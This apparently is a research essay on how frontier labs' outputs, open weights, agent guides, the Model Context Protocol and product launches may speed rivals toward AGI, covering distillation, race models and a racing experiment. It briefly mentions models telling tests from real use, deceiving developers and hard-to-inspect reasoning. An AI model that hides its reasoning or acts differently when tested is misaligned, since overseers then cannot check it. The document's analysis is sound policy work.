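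In September, Anthropic made a further disclosure of more than 23 million exchanges, which it linked to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It had told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was harvesting outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

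Lambert estimates that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them from the exchanges disclosed in February. The Olmo team's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens, so this is plenty to improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert dismisses as negligible, would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens if they were the same length. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1, so in that case DeepSeek had enough for a serious experiment. However, many of its exchanges had other purposes, such as grading answers or rewriting responses on politically sensitive subjects, and DeepSeek already had a reasoning model of its own.

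These counts measure how hard the companies tried and are a poor guide to how much their models improved. Lambert points out that training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Anthropic had an unusual chance to study the effect because it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic reported the campaign's timing and volume but did not estimate how much the model improved.

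Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and building 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several programming agents.

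The documents show that distillation has become routine in Chinese industry and that Beijing encourages it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But the examples mostly concern small or specialized models, and GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. The examples provide little evidence of how Moonshot or Z.ai trains its best models.

### How the accused have replied

Most of the public responses to accusations of distillation have come from China's government. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard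 technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

When the Trump administration made its accusation against Moonshot that month, it also defended open-weight models in general, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry replied that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models" (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Thinking Machines has confirmed distilling Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a small scale. The cases differ, at least legally, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

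Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about distillation in November, and Alibaba did not respond to questions about its researchers' papers.

### How much difference has it made?

*What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA described distillation as central to China's AI strategy. One American official told Reuters that the US government believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts may be biased, since the US government is competing with China and Chinese developers prefer to credit their own engineers.

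Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". *2028* (2026), the company's policy essay from May, also names talent and gaps in American export controls as reasons that Chinese labs stay close. It estimates that closing those gaps and stopping distillation could together secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with "at least several months" at the time. The essay does not estimate how much of the difference would come from tighter chip controls and how much from stopping distillation.

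Anthropic sells the outputs in question and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it would benefit in two ways if people accepted the argument that Chinese progress comes from copying. If the argument is right, that progress is not evidence that the chip controls have failed. Anthropic's interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to want a measurement of how much copying contributes, and Anthropic has not published one.

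Lambert thinks distillation helps but is not crucial. He says fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers used to provide a large share of a model's final ability, but that share has shrunk as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to help most when a follower enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as research-level physics. He also reports that open research teams have struggled to benefit from using the strongest models as teachers, and that smaller ones often work better. Lambert relies on synthetic data to build open models, so restrictions on distillation would hurt his work.

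Lambert also cites timing. Claude Fable 5 went on sale only about a month before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and he thinks it probably came too late to affect K3, which contradicts the US government's accusation. But when Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that a follower can react quickly, and that MiniMax expected the newest model to be worth learning from. A month could be long enough to add some of Fable 5's answers to a late round of fine-tuning, though not to build most of K3 from them.

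The strongest example on Lambert's side is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai said that more extensive later training was "all we did" to improve it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that a company can't distill training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practices) or the systems for running them at scale. American data companies will apparently sell Chinese developers some of the same environments that American labs use. Lambert also thinks that Z.ai releases models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, which makes Z.ai look closer to them than it is.

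But outputs can also contribute to this later training. Anthropic says that distillers collect reinforcement learning tasks as well as answers, and that DeepSeek used Claude to grade its model's work. Lambert thinks the known amounts of output were too small to have had a substantial effect.

Followers could replace much of what they get from distillation, but doing so would take longer and cost more. Beren observes that American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same, but asking Claude is faster and far cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill?* similarly predicts that ending distillation would cause a temporary setback, which would be worst for independent labs because large technology companies have valuable data of their own.

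Changes in the gap between Chinese and American models do not establish how much distillation helps. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's capability index, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and only 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about nine points. If distillation was becoming more common over that period, as the Reuters documents suggest, it was not enough to keep the gap closing. But the gap might have grown more without it, and SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't separate copied progress from original work.

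By November 2026, there was some evidence that followers slow down when leading models become harder to distill. OpenAI and Anthropic had added safeguards against distillation, and a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that these had slowed the company's work. Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards and said that Z.ai hoped to finish the model by the end of the year. New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay it further.

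If that account is right, Z.ai depends on American outputs to some extent, whether or not it used them for GLM-5.3. But the delay from November to the end of the year is only about a month, and the safeguards explain only part of it. Z.ai also lost only some of its access, since other strong models remained available. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. These reports rest on anonymous sources, but they are more consistent with distillation saving weeks or months per model than with it being the main source of Chinese progress.

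### What open weights add

A developer that downloads a model's weights gets the result of its training for free. Meta used more than twice as much compute to train Llama 2 70B as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. From July 2023, other developers could take the trained model and teach it a new language or train it to use tools at a small fraction of the original cost. A developer that only buys a model's answers still needs its own capable base model to train on them.

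Weights also allow better distillation. A developer that runs the teacher on its own chips can read the full probabilities that closed services withhold, so it can use the original 2015 distillation method. It can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. These probabilities show where in the answer the student went wrong, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives only one reward for the whole answer. Lambert says developers increasingly depend on a version of on-policy distillation with several teachers.

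Meta can't recall copies of Llama once developers have downloaded them, whereas Anthropic can close a customer's account. Open models' licenses still impose some conditions, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes. Llama's license includes rules on acceptable use, and Llama 4's requires developers to put "Llama" in the names of derived models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under the much looser Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone modify and sell the model. A follower can also remove an open model's safeguards by training it further.

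But a developer can't learn how to make a better model from weights alone. Lambert distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Someone with Llama's weights can examine its design in detail but must still work out which data Meta used and which experiments failed. The weights also stay as they were at release, while leading labs go on to build better models.

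Open weights from American companies mattered most in the early years. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese labs initially built on Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. DeepSeek was still using Llama in January 2025, when it trained two Llama models, along with Qwen models, on R1's outputs. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70 percent on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

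By then the leading Chinese developers had strong base models of their own and little need for American ones. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists only one American release between August 2024 and August 2026, gpt-oss. Over the same period it lists the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen3, MiniMax-M1 and several versions of Kimi and GLM. In 2026, Cursor and Harvey chose Kimi as a base for their own products.

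If Kimi K3 did learn from Claude, as alleged, a frontier lab that publishes no weights can still contribute to open models indirectly. Distillation by one well-equipped follower can then help thousands of developers who never had access to the original model and could not have afforded to distill it themselves. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* objects that Western companies may lawfully learn from such Chinese models but not directly from GPT's or Claude's outputs. Sequoia invests in AI companies, some of which would benefit from permission to learn from those outputs.

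## Do the labs' guides and tools for outside developers help them build more advanced AI?

Frontier labs also openly give outside developers many guides and tools, including instructions for building agents, software for running them and standards for connecting them to other systems. Nearly all of this material is meant for building products on finished models, and it contains almost nothing about training them. But developers behind the frontier have found ways to use some of it in training.

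### What a reader of Anthropic's guide learns

One of the best-known guides is Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by the engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, which dates from December 2024. Willison called it the clearest practical guide he had seen to systems that combine several model calls. Schluntz and Zhang distinguish agents, in which the model decides what to do next, from workflows, in which the developer's code fixes the steps. They describe five kinds of workflow:

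| Workflow | How it works | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call to the model works on the previous call's answer | Write an outline, check it, then write the document |
| Routing | The system sorts requests and sends each to a suitable prompt or model | Send easy questions to a cheaper model |
| Parallelization | Several calls run at once, on parts of a task or on the same task | Have several prompts look for flaws in a program |
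| Orchestrator-workers | One model divides up the task and passes the parts to others | Change many files in a program |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One model writes, another criticizes, and they repeat | Improve a literary translation |

An agent needs only a loop in which the model receives the result of each action before choosing the next. To build one for customer service, a developer would write functions to look up orders and issue refunds, describe them to the model, and run the loop until the model finishes or reaches a maximum number of steps.

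Much of the practical detail concerns tools. When Anthropic built an agent to fix real software bugs, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the main instructions. The model kept making mistakes with file locations written relative to the current folder until the engineers changed the tool to require full locations. This fixed the problem without changing the model's weights.

A follower could make the same change to an agent that runs on its own model, and the agent might then score higher on tests. But the guide doesn't cover gathering training text, choosing a model's size, designing rewards or keeping thousands of chips working together.

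OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* covers similar topics. It advises developers to start with the most capable model for every task, then use smaller ones where they are accurate enough. It explains how one agent can manage several others or hand a conversation to them, and how to block unsafe requests. It doesn't explain how to train a model either. By early 2026, OpenAI's *Agents* page listed 60 more specific recipes.

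Developers can use a lab's advice with other companies' models. In January 2025, Spring, a project that makes tools for Java programmers, turned the patterns in Anthropic's guide into code that lets developers switch between models (Spring, 2025).

Fine-tuning services teach customers a little about training models. OpenAI, for example, opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. A customer uploads example questions and answers, and OpenAI trains a private version of its model on them. The customer learns to choose examples and judge the results, skills also used in training a model from scratch. However, OpenAI runs the training software and keeps the weights, so the customer can't take the fine-tuned model elsewhere.

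### How the Model Context Protocol spread

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) announced MCP, an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and software. Under MCP, the owner of a service, such as a calendar, runs a small program called a server. The server gives any connected application a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result.

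Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an application and a service. Linking 10 applications to 100 services that way would take 1,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 110.

Anthropic's rivals adopted its MCP standard within about a year. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported MCP, and there were more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). That month, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. OpenAI and Anthropic then worked together on MCP Apps, an extension launched in January 2026 that lets tools return interactive displays, according to the foundation.

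Chinese companies later joined the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), with Huawei and Lenovo joining in February and Alibaba in August (the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026)). Membership shows that a company is interested in a standard but doesn't show how much the company uses it.

Use of MCP has grown very quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026), by MCP maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky, reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Download counts overstate the number of developers because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. Tool calls are a better measure of activity. ChatGPT users' agents made 98 times as many calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the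 Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

Developers have also rebuilt whole agent products. In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Within two days, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had published an open version that scored 55 percent on a test of AI assistants, against 67 percent for OpenAI's. Hugging Face had rebuilt the scaffold, but it got its best result using OpenAI's o1 model. In June 2025, Google released the code of its coding agent, Gemini CLI, and a month later Alibaba adapted the code to its own models as Qwen Code.

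Qwen Code is a clear case of a follower building on a frontier lab's agent software. Using that software gave Alibaba a product sooner, but it didn't make the Qwen models themselves more capable. Connecting a model to a calendar through MCP doesn't make the model itself more capable either. Such tools advance a follower's model only if they affect how the follower trains it.

### Turning tools into training data

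Moonshot used MCP in training less than eight months after Anthropic released it. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot taught its model to use unfamiliar tools:

1. It collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real MCP tools from the code-sharing site GitHub, and had language models invent more than 20,000 others.
2. It created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote tasks for them with criteria for success.
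3. It had the agents attempt the tasks, with language models playing the users and a simulator returning the tools' results. For programming tasks, it also ran real code.
4. It used another model to judge the attempts, and trained Kimi K2 on those that succeeded.

Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 further with reinforcement learning. It reported that the examples of tool use had significantly improved the model's skills, but gave no separate figure for the MCP tools. These real tools made up only about an eighth of the collection, though they covered some areas that the invented ones did not.

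In the academic paper *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) started with about 2,800 MCP servers and kept the 495 that worked properly and could be reached over the internet without a password. They had language models write tasks for the servers' tools, then had three open-weight models, including one from OpenAI, attempt the tasks using agent software from Alibaba and OpenAI. This produced about 1.5 million records of agents at work.

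Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on these records and tested how accurately each used tools. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose by 3.2 points, the 14-billion model's by 7.4, and the 32-billion model's by 8.7. The 32-billion model reached 70.5 percent, level with GPT-4.5, a much larger model. Most of the gain came in conversations with several exchanges, where the largest Qwen model improved from 26 to 47 percent. The smallest model's score on some simple requests fell from 84 to 79 percent.

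This is the most direct evidence that material from a lab's agent standard can improve another developer's model. But the students also learned from the three teacher models' answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those answers from that of having real tools to practice on. The gain is also specific to tool use, so it doesn't show that the models improved at anything else.

Developers would have had other material without MCP. ToolLLM, a 2023 project, had already collected more than 16,000 software interfaces for the same purpose. MCP mainly saved Moonshot and Xu's team some work, because its tool descriptions share a format and its public servers return real results. The supply of MCP tools has since grown. *How are AI agents used?*, a March 2026 study based on MCP servers' documentation, covered 177,000 tools, about 60 times as many as Moonshot had collected.

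### Coding agents in followers' hands

A coding agent could help a follower more directly, by writing its training software and running its experiments. Some Chinese technology companies appear to have used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, despite Anthropic's restrictions on use from China. In July 2026 Beijing warned of a security risk in Claude Code, and Chinese firms rapidly turned to domestic alternatives (Chang 2026, *Beyond Claude Code*).

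By then they had several to choose from. Stan (2026), in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, lists ByteDance's Trae, Alibaba's Qoder, Tencent's CodeBuddy and Z.ai's ZCode. Z.ai released a scaffold for GLM-5.2 that month to compete with Anthropic, according to Shen (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry*. (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai.)

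None of these reports shows which companies used Claude Code to develop models, or how much time it saved them. The saving depends on how much better Claude Code was than the alternatives. If programming takes up 30 percent of a six-month project to develop a model, an agent that doubles programming speed would shorten the project by 15 percent, or about 27 days. A domestic agent that makes programming 1.7 times as fast would save about 23 days, so access to the better agent would save only four or five more. It would save far more if agents could design and run experiments by themselves and only the best agents could do it well.

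Anthropic has limited Claude Fable 5's help with frontier model development out of concern that its tools could help outside developers build more advanced AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules against training competing models clearly cover distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. It is less clear that they apply when an engineer at a rival company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in training software, because the rival's model isn't trained on the answer. Anthropic's commercial terms have also barred customers from using its services to build competing products. That ban is broad enough to cover the bug fix, but such a request can look just like ordinary programming.

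The terms don't restrict what the labs give away. MCP is open source, so a competitor may use it freely. The tool descriptions that Moonshot collected came from public GitHub pages rather than from Claude.

### Customers' money and the next model

Guides and tools could also speed up the frontier labs themselves. A developer who builds a working agent pays the lab for every call the agent makes to the model, and a single task may need dozens of calls. Some of that money funds the lab's next model. This would support the claim that sharing brings the whole field to AGI sooner, even if no follower learned anything.

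The number of potential customers has grown. By late 2025, more than 1.1 million public projects on GitHub used a software kit for calling language models, 178 percent more than a year earlier, according to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*. That count includes projects that earn the labs nothing, and it doesn't show how many developers needed a guide or MCP to get started.

The effect on the pace of progress may be small. If guides and tools bring in enough revenue to raise a lab's spending on compute by 5 percent, and its effective compute grows 17-fold a year (the rough rate used earlier for the leaders), the lab reaches each level of capability about six days sooner (ln 1.05 / ln 17 years). The effect could be larger, because investors who see revenue growing may put in much more than the revenue itself. Agents also need tools to be useful, so revenue that depends on MCP and its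 equivalents might fund well over 5 percent of a lab's budget.

### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued that sharing what language-model agents can and can't do reduces risk from AI even if it speeds up progress. The center's evaluation team, which later became METR, was deciding at the time how much to publish about the agents it had tested.

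Christiano's main reason was that people take too few precautions when they underestimate AI. A lab may guard its weights poorly or wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use, and governments mostly respond to capabilities they can see. People who build models already know roughly what they can do, so published results mainly inform everyone else. Those most eager to scale up AI are also short of chips and trained researchers, so winning over more enthusiasts speeds up progress less than one might expect. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

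He also thought that some of the acceleration would reverse itself. If few people work on agents now, easy improvements pile up, and investors may later pay for them all at once. Making those improvements early leaves fewer for later. Christiano guessed that advancing AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later on. He thought a day would be worth about twice as much by then, because researchers could study more powerful systems. Measured in present days, the net effect is

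0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

Christiano thought the time given back could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.9 days, so the result could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. This part of the argument therefore suggests that the harm from faster progress on agents is smaller than it first appears, but it doesn't establish that such progress is good.

Finally, Christiano argued that agents made from steps people can read are unusually safe. If a model writes out a plan and carries it out one understandable step at a time, people can check each step. Such an agent might also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which he thought was less likely to deceive its developers.

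Critics replied that developers would replace such steps with end-to-end training, in which a model practices whole tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. The model would then do more of its planning internally, where people can't easily inspect it. The critics pointed out that Auto-GPT, a popular 2023 program that split goals into smaller tasks, didn't really work. Christiano expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference to performance.

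The critics were largely right about training. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which Cursor used for Composer 2, is now a standard part of building agents. Hand-designed steps have also become less central. Even in Anthropic's guide, workflows are for predictable tasks, while agents choose their own steps.

But AI systems still have readable interfaces. Reasoning models gain much of their ability by writing out their reasoning, as Christiano expected, and agents act through tools with names and descriptions that people can understand. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (November 2026) announced that MCP servers could supply skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of work, as well as tools. A developer can therefore still check which tools an agent used and what instructions it had. The reasoning between those actions is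 a less reliable record, as R1-Zero's hard-to-read mix of languages showed.

Christiano's argument supports publishing test results more than publishing guides like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which contain many designs and few measurements. He was unsure whether better agent designs were good overall, and said he would hesitate to speed them up on purpose.

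## Do a leading lab's launches make its rivals race harder?

A rival can react to a new model without learning anything about how it works from a paper, the model's weights or its answers. The rival's managers can move staff from other projects, its investors can offer more money, and it can shorten its safety tests to launch something of its own. Both frontier labs and followers can react this way, so a launch could bring the whole field to AGI sooner even if nobody copies it. Several researchers have modeled such races mathematically, but they have reached different conclusions about whether openness makes a race more dangerous.

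### What happens when rivals know each other's positions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

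score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and is a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, the teams' capabilities are close and a team can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions.

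If all teams know each other's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it must drop enough precautions to deter the runner-up from competing. With a lead of Δ over the runner-up, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for three example races:

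| Whose capability each team knows | Two bitter rivals (μ = 2, e = 1) | Five bitter rivals (μ = 2, e = 1) | Two milder rivals, close in capability (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

All three races are safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Between two bitter rivals, the race is most dangerous when both teams' capabilities are known to both, but between the milder rivals this is safer than each team knowing only its own. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, in case the others are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, one that is comfortably ahead can be careful.

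A launch shows rivals how capable the leader is, so in this model it could lead them all to take fewer precautions. But the model only predicts how carefully the winner builds its AI and doesn't predict when the AI will be built.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped two of the earlier model's assumptions: that the highest score always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their version, luck also matters, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. For illustration, suppose one lab puts in 10 percent more effort than its rival and its odds of winning are 1.1 to the power d, where d is decisiveness. It wins 52 percent of the time if d = 1, 72 percent if d = 10 and 99 percent if d = 50.

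When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains a lab too little to justify the risk of an accident, so the race is safe whatever the labs know. As luck matters less and the race becomes more decisive, the most dangerous case is at first the one where each lab knows only its own capability, because a lab may wrongly believe it is behind. Public knowledge of capabilities becomes the most dangerous case only in highly decisive races. In a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that top AI labs regularly publish their capabilities and still invest significantly in safety, which the 2013 model doesn't predict. This fits their version of the model, but doesn't show how much the labs would have invested without rivals.

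If the losing lab can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous overall. The weaker lab takes more care because its choices matter even if it loses, but each lab also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, and the second effect is larger.

A small lead in the race to AGI hasn't settled much so far, because followers have generally matched each new model within months. If AI takes over AI research, though, a lab that is slightly ahead might pull away. Bostrom (2017) made a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judging the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial but warning that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. Tighter competition can leave less time for safety work. If a safety method delays a project by four months, a lab with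 a six-month lead can use it and still finish first, but a lab with a three-month lead can't.

### What happens when labs share every finding

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concluded that labs would slow down if they shared everything at once, which seems to contradict Bostrom's conclusion. Gan's earlier model of diffusion had one leader and one follower. The new one has three equal labs, each of which decides how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. A lab that does more research finishes sooner and so has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

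A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. The prize is a share π of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent. Under a common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff, a reduction of only 0.25 percent would justify the delay, because one of the labs gets the prize whatever their speed, and because the joint payoff would include all of the danger, while a racing lab counts only its own third.

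In Gan's scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

If every lab publishes each finding immediately, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. The labs also advance together, so each one weighs the full danger against the full saving in time. The threshold falls to 0.25 percent, and the labs slow to the 69-month pace without a rule.

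Gan's numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the racing threshold is 1.7 percent instead of 8.25 percent. The result also holds only if delay makes AI safer. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, extra months would only prolong the danger, and the labs wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

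Equality between labs has opposite effects in Gan's model and in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the 2013 model, safety falls to zero when teams know they are level, because either could win by dropping one more precaution. Gan's model holds each lab's safety spending fixed, and no lab can pull ahead because every lab immediately shares in any advance.

Sharing methods slows the labs in Gan's model, but most real launches show what a system can do without revealing the method. Labs that do publish usually wait first. In the model, a three-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^(0.075 × 3), or about 1.25, so a delay of that length restores some of the competition. The model also omits that labs keep some research private and that published findings reach foreign rivals.

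A launch can also attract new competitors. In Gan's scenario, the racing threshold is 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, and the share of compute each lab devotes to research rises from 11 percent to 50 and then 95. These figures assume that the total danger is fixed and each new lab takes on part of it. If each new lab adds danger of its own instead, individual labs need not speed up, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

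Sharing might calm a race more reliably if the leader asked for something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. An ordinary paper or product launch comes with no such condition.

### An experiment with a simple race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such races by pairing participants in a game about AI development. In each round, a player moved forward one step by choosing Safe or 1.5 steps by choosing Unsafe. Unsafe choices earned more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had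 a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players couldn't know when the game would end.

The experiment didn't support the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. In the fullest model, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65.

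The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Being ahead reduced Unsafe play after both players had chosen Safe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on the player's own previous choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that a rival's lead makes them reckless. Players in a short game also have far less to lose than the managers of an AI company.

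### Google and investors after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to work on AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Pichai said the merger would significantly accelerate the company's progress.

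Google already had much of the technology. It had presented LaMDA, a model for conversation, in May 2021 and the 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM in April 2022, and DeepMind had described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022. So Bard's quick arrival mainly shows that Google became more willing to release what it had, which doesn't by itself bring AGI closer. The merger is better evidence of faster research because it let the two groups combine their staff and chips. But Google had a reason to merge the groups even without a rival's launch, because larger models were becoming too expensive to develop twice.

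Investors also reacted strongly. In 2023, Wasil and colleagues cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic, and expected new AGI labs to appear every year. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 total.

Some of this money was coming anyway. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, newspapers reported talks about a further investment. The two new companies that Wasil and colleagues named, Adept and Generally Intelligent, both dated from 2022. The competition was older still. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in 2017, described industry groups competing for a limited pool of researchers and a Chinese government that aimed to lead the world in AI.

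Even so, ChatGPT probably explains a large part of the eightfold rise, since overall private investment in AI fell in 2023. The extra money could speed progress substantially. If a launch led investors to double a lab's compute permanently, and effective compute was growing 17-fold a year (the rough rate used earlier), the lab would reach each level of capability about three months sooner (ln 2 / ln 17 years). If the same investors would have paid a year later anyway, the lab's gain would disappear after that year, except for any discoveries it had made in the meantime.

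### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

A week after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, shares in AI companies fell sharply, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Altman wrote on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

R1 can have sped up OpenAI's launch of o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, by days at most. OpenAI released the model on January 31, but it had announced it in December and planned to launch it around the end of January. The large spending plans announced that month don't show much of a reaction either. Microsoft said on January 3, before R1's release, that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan, the day after R1's release, too soon for R1 to have caused it.

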